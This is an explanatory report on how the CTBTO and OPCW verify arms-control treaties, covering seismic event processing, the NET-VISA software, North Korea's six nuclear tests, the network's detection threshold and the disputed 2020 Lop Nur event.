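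### From a tremor to a line in the bulletin

When the ground shakes in central Asia, the waves reach several primary stations within minutes, and the stations send their recordings to Vienna, mostly by satellite. After a break in the connection, a station sends its newest data first so that the data centre can catch up with events. The communications network averaged 36 gigabytes a day in 2025, compared with about 3 megabytes a day in the 1991 test.

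Software in Vienna first processes each station's seismic recordings separately, in ten-minute blocks. It compares the average strength of the signal over about one second with the average over roughly the previous minute. If the ratio exceeds a set threshold, often about 3.5, the software registers a detection. It then measures the signal's arrival time, strength, direction and "slowness". Slowness is the time the wave takes to cross each kilometre of ground, and it gives a rough idea of how far the wave has come.

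The software next groups detections that appear to belong to the same event. More than 100 earthquakes may occur in a day, and their waves overlap, so the software can easily combine signals from two events or split one event in two. Once it has a plausible group, it can calculate where the signals came from.

To find the location, the software starts with a guess at the place, depth and time of the event. It calculates when the waves should have reached each station and compares the prediction with the observation. For each measurement *i* it computes

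*r*ᵢ = (observedᵢ − predictedᵢ) / σᵢ

where σᵢ is the expected error, which includes both the error in the measurement and the error in the model of how waves travel through the Earth. Dividing by it gives the more reliable measurements more influence. The software then adjusts the guess to make the sum of the squares of all the *r*ᵢ as small as possible, and repeats the calculation. It stops when a further step would move the event by less than half a kilometre and half a second. The result comes with an ellipse on the map that should contain the true location nine times out of ten.

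To be listed, an event also needs enough evidence, measured in points. In the system Coyne and colleagues describe, only primary seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations count. The first wave to reach a seismic array earns 1.0 for its arrival time, 0.4 for its direction and 0.4 for its slowness. Two arrays therefore give 3.6 points, just above the 3.55 needed for the automatic lists. The bulletin that analysts check requires 4.6 points and in practice at least three stations. Raising these thresholds would remove more false events but also more small real ones.

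The automatic lists come out in three versions, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. The first is ready within an hour and prompts requests for recordings from auxiliary seismic stations, mainly those within about 3,300 kilometres of the event, to help refine its location. Infrasound data arrive later because the sound travels slowly. The second list appears within four hours and includes both the auxiliary seismic data and the infrasound data. The third appears within six hours and includes data that arrived late.

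Human analysts then check every event on the third list. They delete false events, correct arrival times, separate events that the software has merged and search for any it has missed. Other analysts review the results before the centre publishes them as the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, gives the number of events at each stage from June 1999 to May 2023. The table converts these totals into daily averages.

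| Stage | Deadline | Total events | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final automatic list | 6 hours | 1,270,000 | 145 |
| Events that analysts saved | None published | 945,000 | 108 |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | 10 days | 760,000 | 87 |

The last two rows differ by the events that analysts considered real but that did not meet the bulletin's stricter requirements. The numbers also vary widely around the averages. The earthquakes off Sumatra in December 2004 and Japan in March 2011 each set off thousands of aftershocks, which the analysts had to sort out one by one.

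Once the treaty is in force, the analysts will have two days to publish the bulletin instead of ten. Arlington's analysts met a similar deadline for a year and a half, but their bulletins listed an average of only 53 events a day. The number of analysts in Vienna has grown much more slowly than the work. Qorbani and colleagues estimated that at least 20 per cent of the work exceeded the team's capacity, so the team often needed two outside helpers. The team would probably need more staff or better software to meet the two-day deadline.

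### Which events still look suspicious

After publication, another program removes events that are clearly natural. Its most effective test compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along the top. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong body waves. The program also removes events deeper than anyone could have drilled.

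Many small events cannot go through this test. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, who studied 25 years of results at the data centre, expected about 32 per cent of reviewed events to be screened out as natural. Another 35 per cent would be too small to consider, and 19 per cent would lack sufficient data. The remaining 14 per cent, about a dozen events a day at the long-term average rate, would go through the test and still not look clearly natural. Mines and quarries routinely set off explosions, so an event that is not screened out is not evidence of a nuclear test.

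Member states receive the remaining list and the recordings, and make the final judgement. Norway has NORSAR to interpret the recordings, with staff on duty around the clock, but many countries have no such institute. All have an equal right to the data, but a government gains little from it without people who can interpret them. In 2022 the secretariat began a programme to help every signatory use the data. By the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres, including Latvia and Somalia that year.

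### Where machine learning helps

Machine learning has been part of this work since before the treaty. In April 1994 the Arlington centre began using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to identify types of seismic wave. Grouping detections into events was harder. In 1996 Arlington introduced software for this called Global Association, which later moved to Vienna. It made many mistakes. Analysts in Arlington rejected about half of the events on the automatic lists and had to add about a tenth of the events in the final bulletin themselves.

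In 2009 the CTBTO asked academic researchers whether machine learning could do better. This led to NET-VISA, a program that searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. For any proposed set, it calculates how probable the detections would be. It takes account of where earthquakes usually happen, how likely each station is to miss a signal and how often it registers a false one. It then adds, moves and removes events to find a more probable set. The program estimates many of these probabilities from bulletins that analysts have corrected.

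Earthquake history could mislead a program meant to detect nuclear tests, because a government might choose a site with no known earthquakes. NET-VISA's designers therefore gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. The program can't rule out any location, though it may still need stronger evidence at such a site than in an earthquake zone.

NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than the older software, according to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017). But analysts were already finding by hand many of the events the older software missed, so the effect on their final results was bound to be smaller. Since January 2018 they have used NET-VISA to suggest events missing from the automatic list. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, compares the 1,200 days after this change with two earlier periods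 of the same length. Analysts saved 4.6 per cent more events, or about seven more a day. The number of events they found by scanning for omissions rose by 17.9 per cent.

The second study is better evidence of what the CTBTO gained, though it cannot show that NET-VISA caused the whole increase. New stations were also joining the network, which would have raised the number of detectable events. But the older software's list became slightly shorter in the same period, probably because there were fewer earthquakes, which makes it more likely that NET-VISA caused much of the increase.

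In 2025 the member states' verification working group approved a larger role for the program. The program's list of events will replace the older software's as the starting point for the analysts' review, though analysts will still check every event. Adoption had taken sixteen years, but the CTBTO had run both programs side by side since 2017 and could compare them on the same data. Ali and colleagues expected the change to reduce the time spent searching for missed events, which would help a team whose workload keeps growing.

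## What the network detected in North Korea, and where its sensitivity ends

North Korea is the only country that has declared nuclear tests this century, and the CTBTO's network detected all six of them. They were a fairly easy trial for the network. North Korea announced the first one six days in advance, claimed each of them afterwards and used the same site every time, so after 2006 analysts knew where to look.

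### Six tests in eleven years

The table gives magnitudes from the data centre in Vienna and rough yields calculated from them with a formula explained below. The area is the ground within which the explosion probably took place. A dash marks a figure missing from CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

| Test | Magnitude | Stations | Area (km²) | Xenon linked to the test | Yield by formula (kilotons) |
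|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 | Yes, after 12 days | 0.3 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 265 | No | 1.2 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 181 | Yes, after about 55 days | 4 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | 214 | Inconclusive | 3.4 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | – | – | No | 7 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | Over 100 | – | No | 160 |

More stations recorded the later tests because the explosions were larger and the network had grown. It had 130 seismic stations in 2009 and 160 by February 2013, according to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). The figures for January 2016 look slightly worse than those for 2013 partly because they date from the day after the test, whereas the 2013 figures include data that arrived over three days. Even the area within which the network located the 2006 test was small enough for an on-site inspection, which the test-ban treaty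 limits to 1,000 square kilometres.

### Xenon in northern Canada, 2006

At the time of the first test, the CTBTO had certified 178 of its 337 planned facilities, and the network was running in test mode. CTBTO (2007) reported a year later that the data centre had nonetheless sent member states its analysis on the treaty's schedule.

The recordings showed where and when something had exploded. To find out whether the explosion was nuclear, the CTBTO had to wait for radioactive gas, and only 11 of its stations could then detect xenon. One of them, at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres from the test site, picked up xenon-133 twelve days after the explosion, according to CTBTO's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* (2009). Uranium and plutonium atoms produce this form of xenon when they split. Half of it decays in about five days, so only about a fifth of what the explosion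 had made was left after twelve.

Civilian facilities also release xenon-133, so analysts used weather data to trace the air at Yellowknife back to its possible origins, a technique called atmospheric transport modelling. The result was consistent with a leak from North Korea. In 2007 the CTBTO wrote that the xenon "supported the hypothesis" of such a leak, but its current overview states that the xenon confirmed the explosion was nuclear. The older wording is more accurate because the evidence was a faint trace at one distant station.

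### The gas that came late

By the second test, in May 2009, the CTBTO had 22 stations that could detect xenon, with more of them near North Korea than before. It hoped to find the gas within days but found none, apparently because the rock had sealed it in, where extra stations could not detect it. The seismic evidence was strong, but CTBTO experts saw signals like those of an earthquake alongside clear signs of an explosion. This can happen when an explosion releases strain already stored in the surrounding rock.

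Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations detected the third test, on 12 February 2013. Member states had the first data before North Korea announced the test. Analysts worked around the clock and issued the reviewed bulletin by about 17:00 UTC the next day, more than a day before the deadline that will apply once the treaty is in force.

A month after the test, the CTBTO reported that it had found no radioactive gas from it. In early April, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon, and a station at Ussuriysk in Russia detected it later. Air can travel from North Korea to Japan in a few days, so the gas must have stayed underground for weeks. It may have seeped out slowly, or somebody may have opened a tunnel.

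The age of the gas linked it to the test. After *t* days, the fraction of a radioactive substance that remains is

2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is its half-life. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so after 55 days only about one part in 1,400 remains. Another form, xenon-131m, has a half-life of about 12 days, and about one part in 25 remains. The proportion between the two changes steadily and shows roughly how long ago the atoms split. At Takasaki it pointed to a date more than 50 days earlier, which fitted the February test.

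After the fourth test, in January 2016, several stations measured xenon that could have come from the explosion or from another source. CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) called these readings inconclusive and noted that the chance of a better measurement was shrinking as the gas decayed. The network linked xenon to only two of the six tests.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

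In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, pushing the ground outwards in some directions and pulling it inwards in others. The slip also produces strong shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first movement of the ground should be upwards at every station. It produces mostly compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path.

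Analysts can check an event's depth and surface waves, as the data centre's screening program does, and can also compare the strength of its compressional and shear waves. Small events are harder to classify because their surface waves may be too faint to measure and background noise can hide the first movement.

Recordings of earlier events from the same place help analysts identify a new one. On 27 February 2022, an event of magnitude 4.8, about as strong as North Korea's test of January 2016, occurred close to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. The waves from North Korea in January 2016 closely resembled those from its 2013 test. The CTBTO announced within a day that the 2016 event was a man-made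 explosion, but would not call it nuclear without radioactive evidence.

It was cautious because conventional explosives can produce seismic waves similar to those of a nuclear bomb. American scientists use this similarity in their research. On 30 September 2026 they set off chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve their detection of small nuclear tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) notes that the British government has argued that no remote method can show beyond doubt that an underground event was a nuclear explosion, or even that people caused it.

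For large explosions, this mostly doesn't matter in practice. Nobody could plausibly have hauled 160,000 tonnes of TNT into a North Korean mountain in 2017, so there was little doubt that the explosion was nuclear, even without the xenon. An explosion of a few tonnes could plausibly be conventional, because a single lorry could carry the explosives.

### From magnitude to yield

In 1992 Frode Ringdal, the scientific secretary of the Geneva expert group, and two colleagues published a formula based on Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan:

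*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude measured from body waves and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. Rearranging it gives the yield:

log₁₀ *Y* = (*m* − 4.45) / 0.75

For the 2006 test, (4.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 is about −0.47, which gives a yield of 0.34 kilotons, or 340 tonnes. For 2017, (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 is 2.2, which gives a yield of 158 kilotons. The 2017 explosion was two magnitude units larger and more than 450 times as powerful.

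Small errors in magnitude also produce large errors in yield. An error of 0.1 changes the yield estimate by about a third, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of 2.5. Estimates for the 2017 test varied accordingly, with South Korea first putting the yield at 50 kilotons, while Japan settled on 160 and Norway's NORSAR on 250.

Geology is one source of error in estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude. The rock deep below Nevada is hotter than that below eastern Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the waves, so an explosion of the same yield registers three or four tenths of a magnitude unit lower in Nevada. This once had political consequences. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but that distrust and allegations of cheating kept the agreement from taking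 effect until 1990. Some of the allegations came from Americans who had estimated Soviet yields from magnitudes using a formula better suited to Nevada.

Deeper explosions also produce weaker seismic waves, because the weight of the rock above holds the explosion in. North Korea dug its tunnels into a mountain and probably buried its small tests deeper than the Soviet Union would have. The yields in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The US government estimated the 2006 test at less than one kiloton, which is consistent with a yield well above 340 tonnes.

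### How small an explosion can the network identify?

In February 2026, the head of the CTBTO secretariat, Robert Floyd, gave the network's detection threshold as about 500 tonnes of TNT. The treaty also bans smaller nuclear explosions, so his earlier claim that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO 2025) was too broad. He made that claim in October 2025, after President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing.

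The 500-tonne threshold corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2 under Ringdal's formula. The half-built network still detected the 2006 test, which had a slightly lower magnitude. This was possible because the threshold describes what the network can reliably detect anywhere on Earth, and the network is more sensitive in some regions.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) provides an independent check for the area around Lop Nur. Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who helped write the data centre's chapter in the seismology manual, counted the events in the centre's reviewed bulletin by magnitude. Small earthquakes normally outnumber large ones in a regular proportion. Below a magnitude of about 4.0, the bulletin lists fewer events than this proportion implies, so it must be missing many real ones. By the formula, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to about 250 tonnes,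 which is within a factor of two of the CTBTO's figure.

According to Chalmers and Wingo, the US National Academy of Sciences calculated that a government that wanted to cheat would have to keep its test below about 100 tonnes to be 90 per cent confident of escaping the seismic network. Between 100 and 500 tonnes, the network might miss a test, but the government could not count on that.

### The accusation against China

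On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (Michigan Public, 2026). Washington had voiced concerns about Lop Nur since 2019, but this was its first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

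Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence. A CTBTO station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," he said, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reported that he also ruled out an earthquake and a mining blast.

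Floyd issued a statement on each of those two days:

| | 6 February | 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| Events on 22 June 2020 | None with the characteristics of a nuclear test | Two very small ones, 12 seconds apart |
| What the network can do at 500 tonnes or more | "Detect" tests | "Identify" tests |
| Conclusion | Later analysis had not changed the finding | The data alone cannot show the cause with confidence |

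The second statement is more careful, because nobody can say that an event of unknown cause lacked the characteristics of a nuclear test. The change from "detect" to "identify" was also an improvement, since the network had evidently detected events far below its stated limit. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the CTBTO first reported nothing suspicious and then reported two events, and suspected that it had been in contact with the US government in between. A simpler possibility is that the first statement described what analysts had put in the reviewed bulletin for that day. Kitov found only one event from the region in that bulletin, an earthquake of magnitude 3.87 more than an hour after the alleged test.

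China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, had already argued on 11 February that the CTBTO's finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). The finding did not demonstrate this, because the network cannot reliably detect tests below 500 tonnes, about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and so cannot rule them out. The statement that Li cited also gave this threshold (CTBTO, 2026).

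### What one station can show

The American case also has a weakness, because its public evidence is one weak signal, and a single station gives only a rough position. The coordinates the CTBTO published lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site, by Osugi's account, and nearly 60 kilometres from each other.

The distance between the two events matters because one explanation for the double signal is that an underground explosion left a cavity, and the roof then fell in and caused a second tremor. Something similar probably happened in North Korea in 2017. NK News reported that American seismologists recorded what they classed as a collapse about eight minutes after that year's test. SWP, a German research institute, thinks the same thing happened at Lop Nur. That would be impossible if the two events were really 60 kilometres apart, but their positions are too uncertain to rule it out.

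NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the alleged time. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. SWP goes further and says the signal matches neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast, though it too accepts that the evidence is inconclusive. NORSAR's judgement deserves more weight because its seismologists analysed the signal themselves.

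By Ringdal's formula, an explosion of magnitude 2.75 has a yield of 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) kilotons, which is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tonnes. The CTBTO's threshold is about 90 times higher. The result is very rough, because Ringdal worked with explosions of kilotons, not tonnes. In theory, the magnitude of very small explosions should change faster with yield, by about one unit for every factor of ten, which would give 20 tonnes. Osugi cites a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP cites a State Department estimate of 10. All these estimates assume that nobody muffled the explosion. The United States says that China did so to weaken the seismic waves, in which case the true yield would be larger.

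### Kitov's search for missed events

Kitov went back to the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, waveform cross-correlation. Where the data centre's standard software reacts to stronger shaking, cross-correlation looks for a familiar shape. It slides a recording of a known event, the template, along the new data and calculates at each point

*c* = Σ*x*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / √(Σ*x*ᵢ² · Σ*s*ᵢ²)

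where *x* stands for the new data and *s* for the template. The value of *c* is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The strength of the signal does not affect it, so the method can find events too faint for the standard software. Kitov writes that it can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten, and that in earlier trials it added 50 to 70 per cent more events to the bulletin.

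Using 76 templates, he found 30 events in a wide area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Two thirds of the 30 occurred within the same nine hours of the day. Because earthquakes can occur at any hour, he concluded that most of the events were probably mining blasts or other industrial activity.

This shows that the region has far more small events than the bulletin lists and that blasting is common there, but it does not settle the dispute. Kitov worked from news reports that gave only the date, so he did not check the signal at 09:18 UTC in particular, and analysts had not reviewed his automatic results. His method also works only if the new event was close to the one that supplied the template, sometimes within a few kilometres. He appears to have taken his templates from a catalogue that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none of them would have been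 a nuclear explosion.

Liang cites two specialists at a US weapons laboratory who thought that using recordings of old tests as templates could let the network detect explosions as small as a few tonnes at known test sites. The templates would be less useful if a government tested somewhere new.

### Evidence from outside the network

Satellite images have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but the site is large and a test might leave no mark on the surface. Nobody has announced finding radioactive material either.

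China could probably clear up much of the uncertainty. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that China's earthquake agency runs a dense network of seismometers, mostly closed to foreigners, and that the geophysicist Paul Richards has suggested asking China for the relevant data. The State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

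The published signal does not justify the American confidence, but the United States may have secret evidence that could. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the country had intelligence beyond the seismic data. According to UNITED24 Media, the Washington Post reported in March that US agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests.

### The inspection that nobody can order

Under the treaty, a member state can request an on-site inspection to resolve such a dispute, and the Executive Council has four days to decide. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. By contrast, a challenge inspection by the OPCW needs no vote in favour. The inspectors should reach the country within six days of the request, because some of the most useful radioactive traces fade within weeks.

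Inspectors would sample air and soil for radioactive material. They could also look for an underground cavity or broken rock by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending vibrations into the ground. In November 2026 the CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

None of this can be used in a real case until the treaty is in force, because until then there is no Executive Council to vote on a request and China has no duty to admit inspectors. China and the United States are both among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before it can take effect, so each has helped block the procedure that could test its claims about the other.

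States can still arrange visits voluntarily. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined, according to SWP.

Even an inspection might not have settled the Lop Nur case. The National Academy of Sciences considered it highly likely that inspectors would find evidence of a nuclear explosion above about 100 tonnes, but that is several times the yield that the June 2020 signal suggests at face value. By now the short-lived traces would also be gone, and those that last for decades would be hard to distinguish from those of China's earlier tests.

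Osugi points to two milder measures in the treaty. A state could demand an explanation from China, which would have to answer within 48 hours. Governments could also give notice of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests. Such notices would hardly have helped here, since a conventional blast of the apparent size would have been far below that threshold.

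### Are national systems better?

The US Air Force Technical Applications Center is a military centre for detecting nuclear explosions, and the United States also has aircraft that collect radioactive particles and gas. In 2006 American intelligence announced that an air sample taken two days after North Korea's test contained radioactive debris. Xenon from the test did not reach the CTBTO's station at Yellowknife until ten days after that sample was taken. Aircraft can fly into the path of the debris, while a fixed station can detect it only after the wind carries it there.

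Governments can also place their sensors around the test sites that worry them most and combine the data with satellite images and intercepted messages. SWP judges that the CTBTO's sensors are often less capable than national ones, though the size of the gap is secret. The CTBTO's stations can still be very good locally, and the public American case about Lop Nur depends on one of them.

National results are harder to use in a dispute because, as Chalmers and Wingo point out, a government may refuse to share evidence that would expose its methods, and others may not trust or understand what it does share. The CTBTO sends the same recordings to every signatory, so NORSAR could check the American claim within days and disagree with it. Kitov could also search the same data for events that everyone had missed.

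The network is world-class in its global coverage and the openness of its data, and it performs better than its design goal of detecting one-kiloton explosions. There is little evidence that it is the most sensitive system at any particular test site, and some evidence that it is not. The Lop Nur dispute also shows both the extent and the limits of trust in the network. The United States publicly relied on the CTBTO's recording and China on its first statement, but neither government's position fits the CTBTO's later conclusion that the data cannot show the cause.

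## Why the two bodies became capable, and what wears their expertise down

The OPCW can identify a nerve agent in a victim's blood, and the CTBTO can detect an underground nuclear test on the other side of the world. Five premises could explain how two small secretariats came to do this:

1. The target is narrow and leaves physical traces.
2. States had built the science before the treaty took effect.
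3. States lend laboratories and stations, while the treaty body sets the standard they must meet.
4. The body can reach places that no single state can.
5. Outsiders can check the results.

None of the five holds completely for either body, and the gaps match the weaknesses that showed up in disputes.

### Traces, and how they disappear

Both secretariats can look for physical evidence that is either present or absent, without guessing at anyone's intentions. A nerve agent has a specific molecular structure, and a large underground explosion shakes the ground whoever sets it off. The secretariats' findings have been least secure where the evidence was ambiguous, as with the chlorine compounds at Douma and the faint tremors near Lop Nur.

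Chemical evidence can also be removed before inspectors arrive. In August 2025 experts from Syria's former weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The secretariat thought they might count as chemical weapons and advised the new Syrian authorities to leave them in place. Poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW, Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

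A state cannot dispose of the seismic evidence of a nuclear test, because stations in several countries record it within minutes. This gives the CTBTO an advantage unrelated to the quality of its staff.

### Science that came before the treaties, and some that came after

Both secretariats began with their main methods already developed. Seismologists had tried out the CTBTO's monitoring system in three worldwide trials. Before the OPCW existed, chemists in several countries had compared their skills by analysing the same samples. Armies had employed such chemists for decades to protect their troops.

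Infrasound is an exception, because the method works even though the negotiators had little experience of it. The network's largest infrasound event up to 2015 was the meteor that broke up over Chelyabinsk in Russia in February 2013. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) reports that the sound circled the globe for days and that the station in Alaska picked it up three times. Pierrick Mialle, an infrasound specialist at the CTBTO, told Oleson that the technology was young and attracting more researchers. A treaty body can therefore help a science to grow if it is patient and has money for instruments. The CTBTO probably could not have built all four of its technologies that way, because governments would have had no evidence when they signed that the system would work.

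### Lending and grading

Member states own and staff the monitoring stations and the designated laboratories. These facilities are useful to other states only because somebody independent has checked them. In 2025 the CTBTO revalidated ten stations, including ones in Norway, Sweden, Finland, Australia and the United States, after repairs or equipment changes.

The OPCW can deal with poor performers more easily than the CTBTO can. It can suspend a laboratory that does badly in a test and send samples to another. The test-ban treaty lists the CTBTO's stations and their locations, so the secretariat cannot replace a poor operator with a better one in a neighbouring country. It can only send spare parts, train the staff and negotiate with the host.

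### Reach that depends on consent

Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told Oleson that the network's great benefit was its presence "in every neighborhood". About a tenth of the working stations were in the United States at the time, but the US government received data from all of them, including those in Russia and China, neither of which would have let the US Air Force install the same instruments.

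The OPCW's reach comes mostly from its legal authority to inspect. In 2025 it carried out 200 inspections of chemical plants and other sites in 39 countries. No foreign intelligence service could ask a chemical company for access on the same terms.

This kind of reach depends on states' cooperation. In June 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin formally asked Sudan to respond to allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the Executive Council decided only to keep the matter under review, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). In March 2026 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Council that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work and had no authority to act on his own initiative. The OPCW had chemists who could have analysed samples from Sudan, but without such a request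 it could not collect any.

### Results that others can check

The CTBTO meets this condition well because every signatory receives the raw recordings. The OPCW meets only half of it, since it publishes proficiency test results but keeps the full reports on real samples secret.

The OPCW became technically skilled without outside checking, so skill does not seem to require it. Such checking matters more for trust. Secrecy helped Russia cast doubt on the laboratories in the Salisbury and Navalny cases, whereas Norwegian analysts could examine the Lop Nur recordings for themselves.

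### The contrast with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has more than 180 members, but no verification body. A support unit of a few people in Geneva organizes meetings and collects the members' voluntary reports. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

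A biological weapon is much harder to define than a nerve agent or an explosion. Dangerous bacteria and viruses occur in nature, and a government can grow a large stock from a tiny sample with equipment that also makes vaccines. It can destroy the stock before an inspection and grow it again afterwards. Finding anthrax bacteria in a patient does not show that anyone made a weapon.

An early example is the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, some American scientists found this believable, and the argument lasted until Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Scientists who visited the city then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Evidence about the weather and the victims' daily routines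 settled the matter, but outsiders could collect it only after the government that had hidden the accident was gone.

Biology does meet some of the other conditions. States have excellent microbiologists, and the UN Secretary-General can send a mission to investigate an alleged biological attack, using experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. But there is no permanent body to grade those laboratories and visit ordinary facilities before anything has gone wrong.

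In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that comes from a South American frog but can also be made by chemists. Arias replied that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans using any toxic chemical to kill, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and that the Biological Weapons Convention might apply as well. Only the chemical treaty, however, has inspectors and a network of tested laboratories.

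The comparison supports the idea that a narrow target matters most, but cannot prove it. The biological weapons treaty has no verification body, partly because the science is hard and partly because governments chose not to create one, and these causes are difficult to separate. Three treaties are also very few to generalize from.

### Does the skill belong to a few rich states?

A sceptic could accept all five premises and still deny that the secretariats are expert, arguing that the skill belongs to a few wealthy states with large defence programmes and that the secretariats only coordinate it.

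Much evidence supports this. Most designated laboratories have military names, and American contractors helped build the CTBTO's data centre before it moved to Vienna. The centre's director in 2015, Randy Bell, had spent the previous nine years running the US government's office for detecting nuclear explosions. The US research branch that included this office had a budget of $393 million that year, while the whole CTBTO had about $126 million. Wallace told Oleson that the United States and other developed countries would always look to their own systems first.

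The two accounts predict different things, though, because a mere coordinator would have little reason or standing to tell its most powerful members that their work was not good enough. But the OPCW suspended Japan's laboratory and gave lower grades to several other laboratories in rich countries. The CTBTO would not endorse the American conclusion about Lop Nur, although the United States is its largest contributor.

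If the secretariats only coordinated, governments could replace a departing official with another competent administrator and notice little change. But the OPCW's member states have repeatedly made exceptions to their own limit on how long staff may serve, because they were worried about losing experienced inspectors. The states presumably know which skills they can supply from home, so their concern suggests that these inspectors are hard to replace.

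The rival account is therefore right about much of the chemistry. If a dozen military laboratories left the OPCW's network, the secretariat could not do their analyses itself. The account fits the CTBTO less well, because that secretariat has its own analysts, and 88 of its 221 professional staff worked in the data centre's division at the end of 2025. The account also leaves out both secretariats' skill in judging other people's measurements, which no single government could exercise on behalf of the rest.

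The best test would be the withdrawal of a major contributor, which has not happened. The CTBTO has already had a partial withdrawal, since the United States paid only part of its dues for 2025.

### Keeping up without making weapons

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report warned of a decline in expertise, which both secretariats have tried to avoid by doing research on detection rather than on weapons. A treaty body that designed new nerve agents would spread the knowledge it was meant to contain and would soon lose the trust of its members.

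This restriction does little harm to the CTBTO's work. A new type of bomb shakes the ground in much the same way as an old one, so the CTBTO's seismologists do not need to know how the bomb works. They do need to know how someone might muffle an explosion, and they depend mainly on states such as the United States for experiments on that.

Chemists have a harder job because a new agent has a new structure. The Novichoks, for example, were added to the convention's lists only after the attack in Salisbury. The OPCW gets much of its knowledge of new agents this way, after somebody has used them. It can then catch up quite quickly. In July 2025 the Executive Council approved new reference data for the inspectors' database, covering both listed chemicals and unlisted ones relevant to the convention, and removed some older entries.

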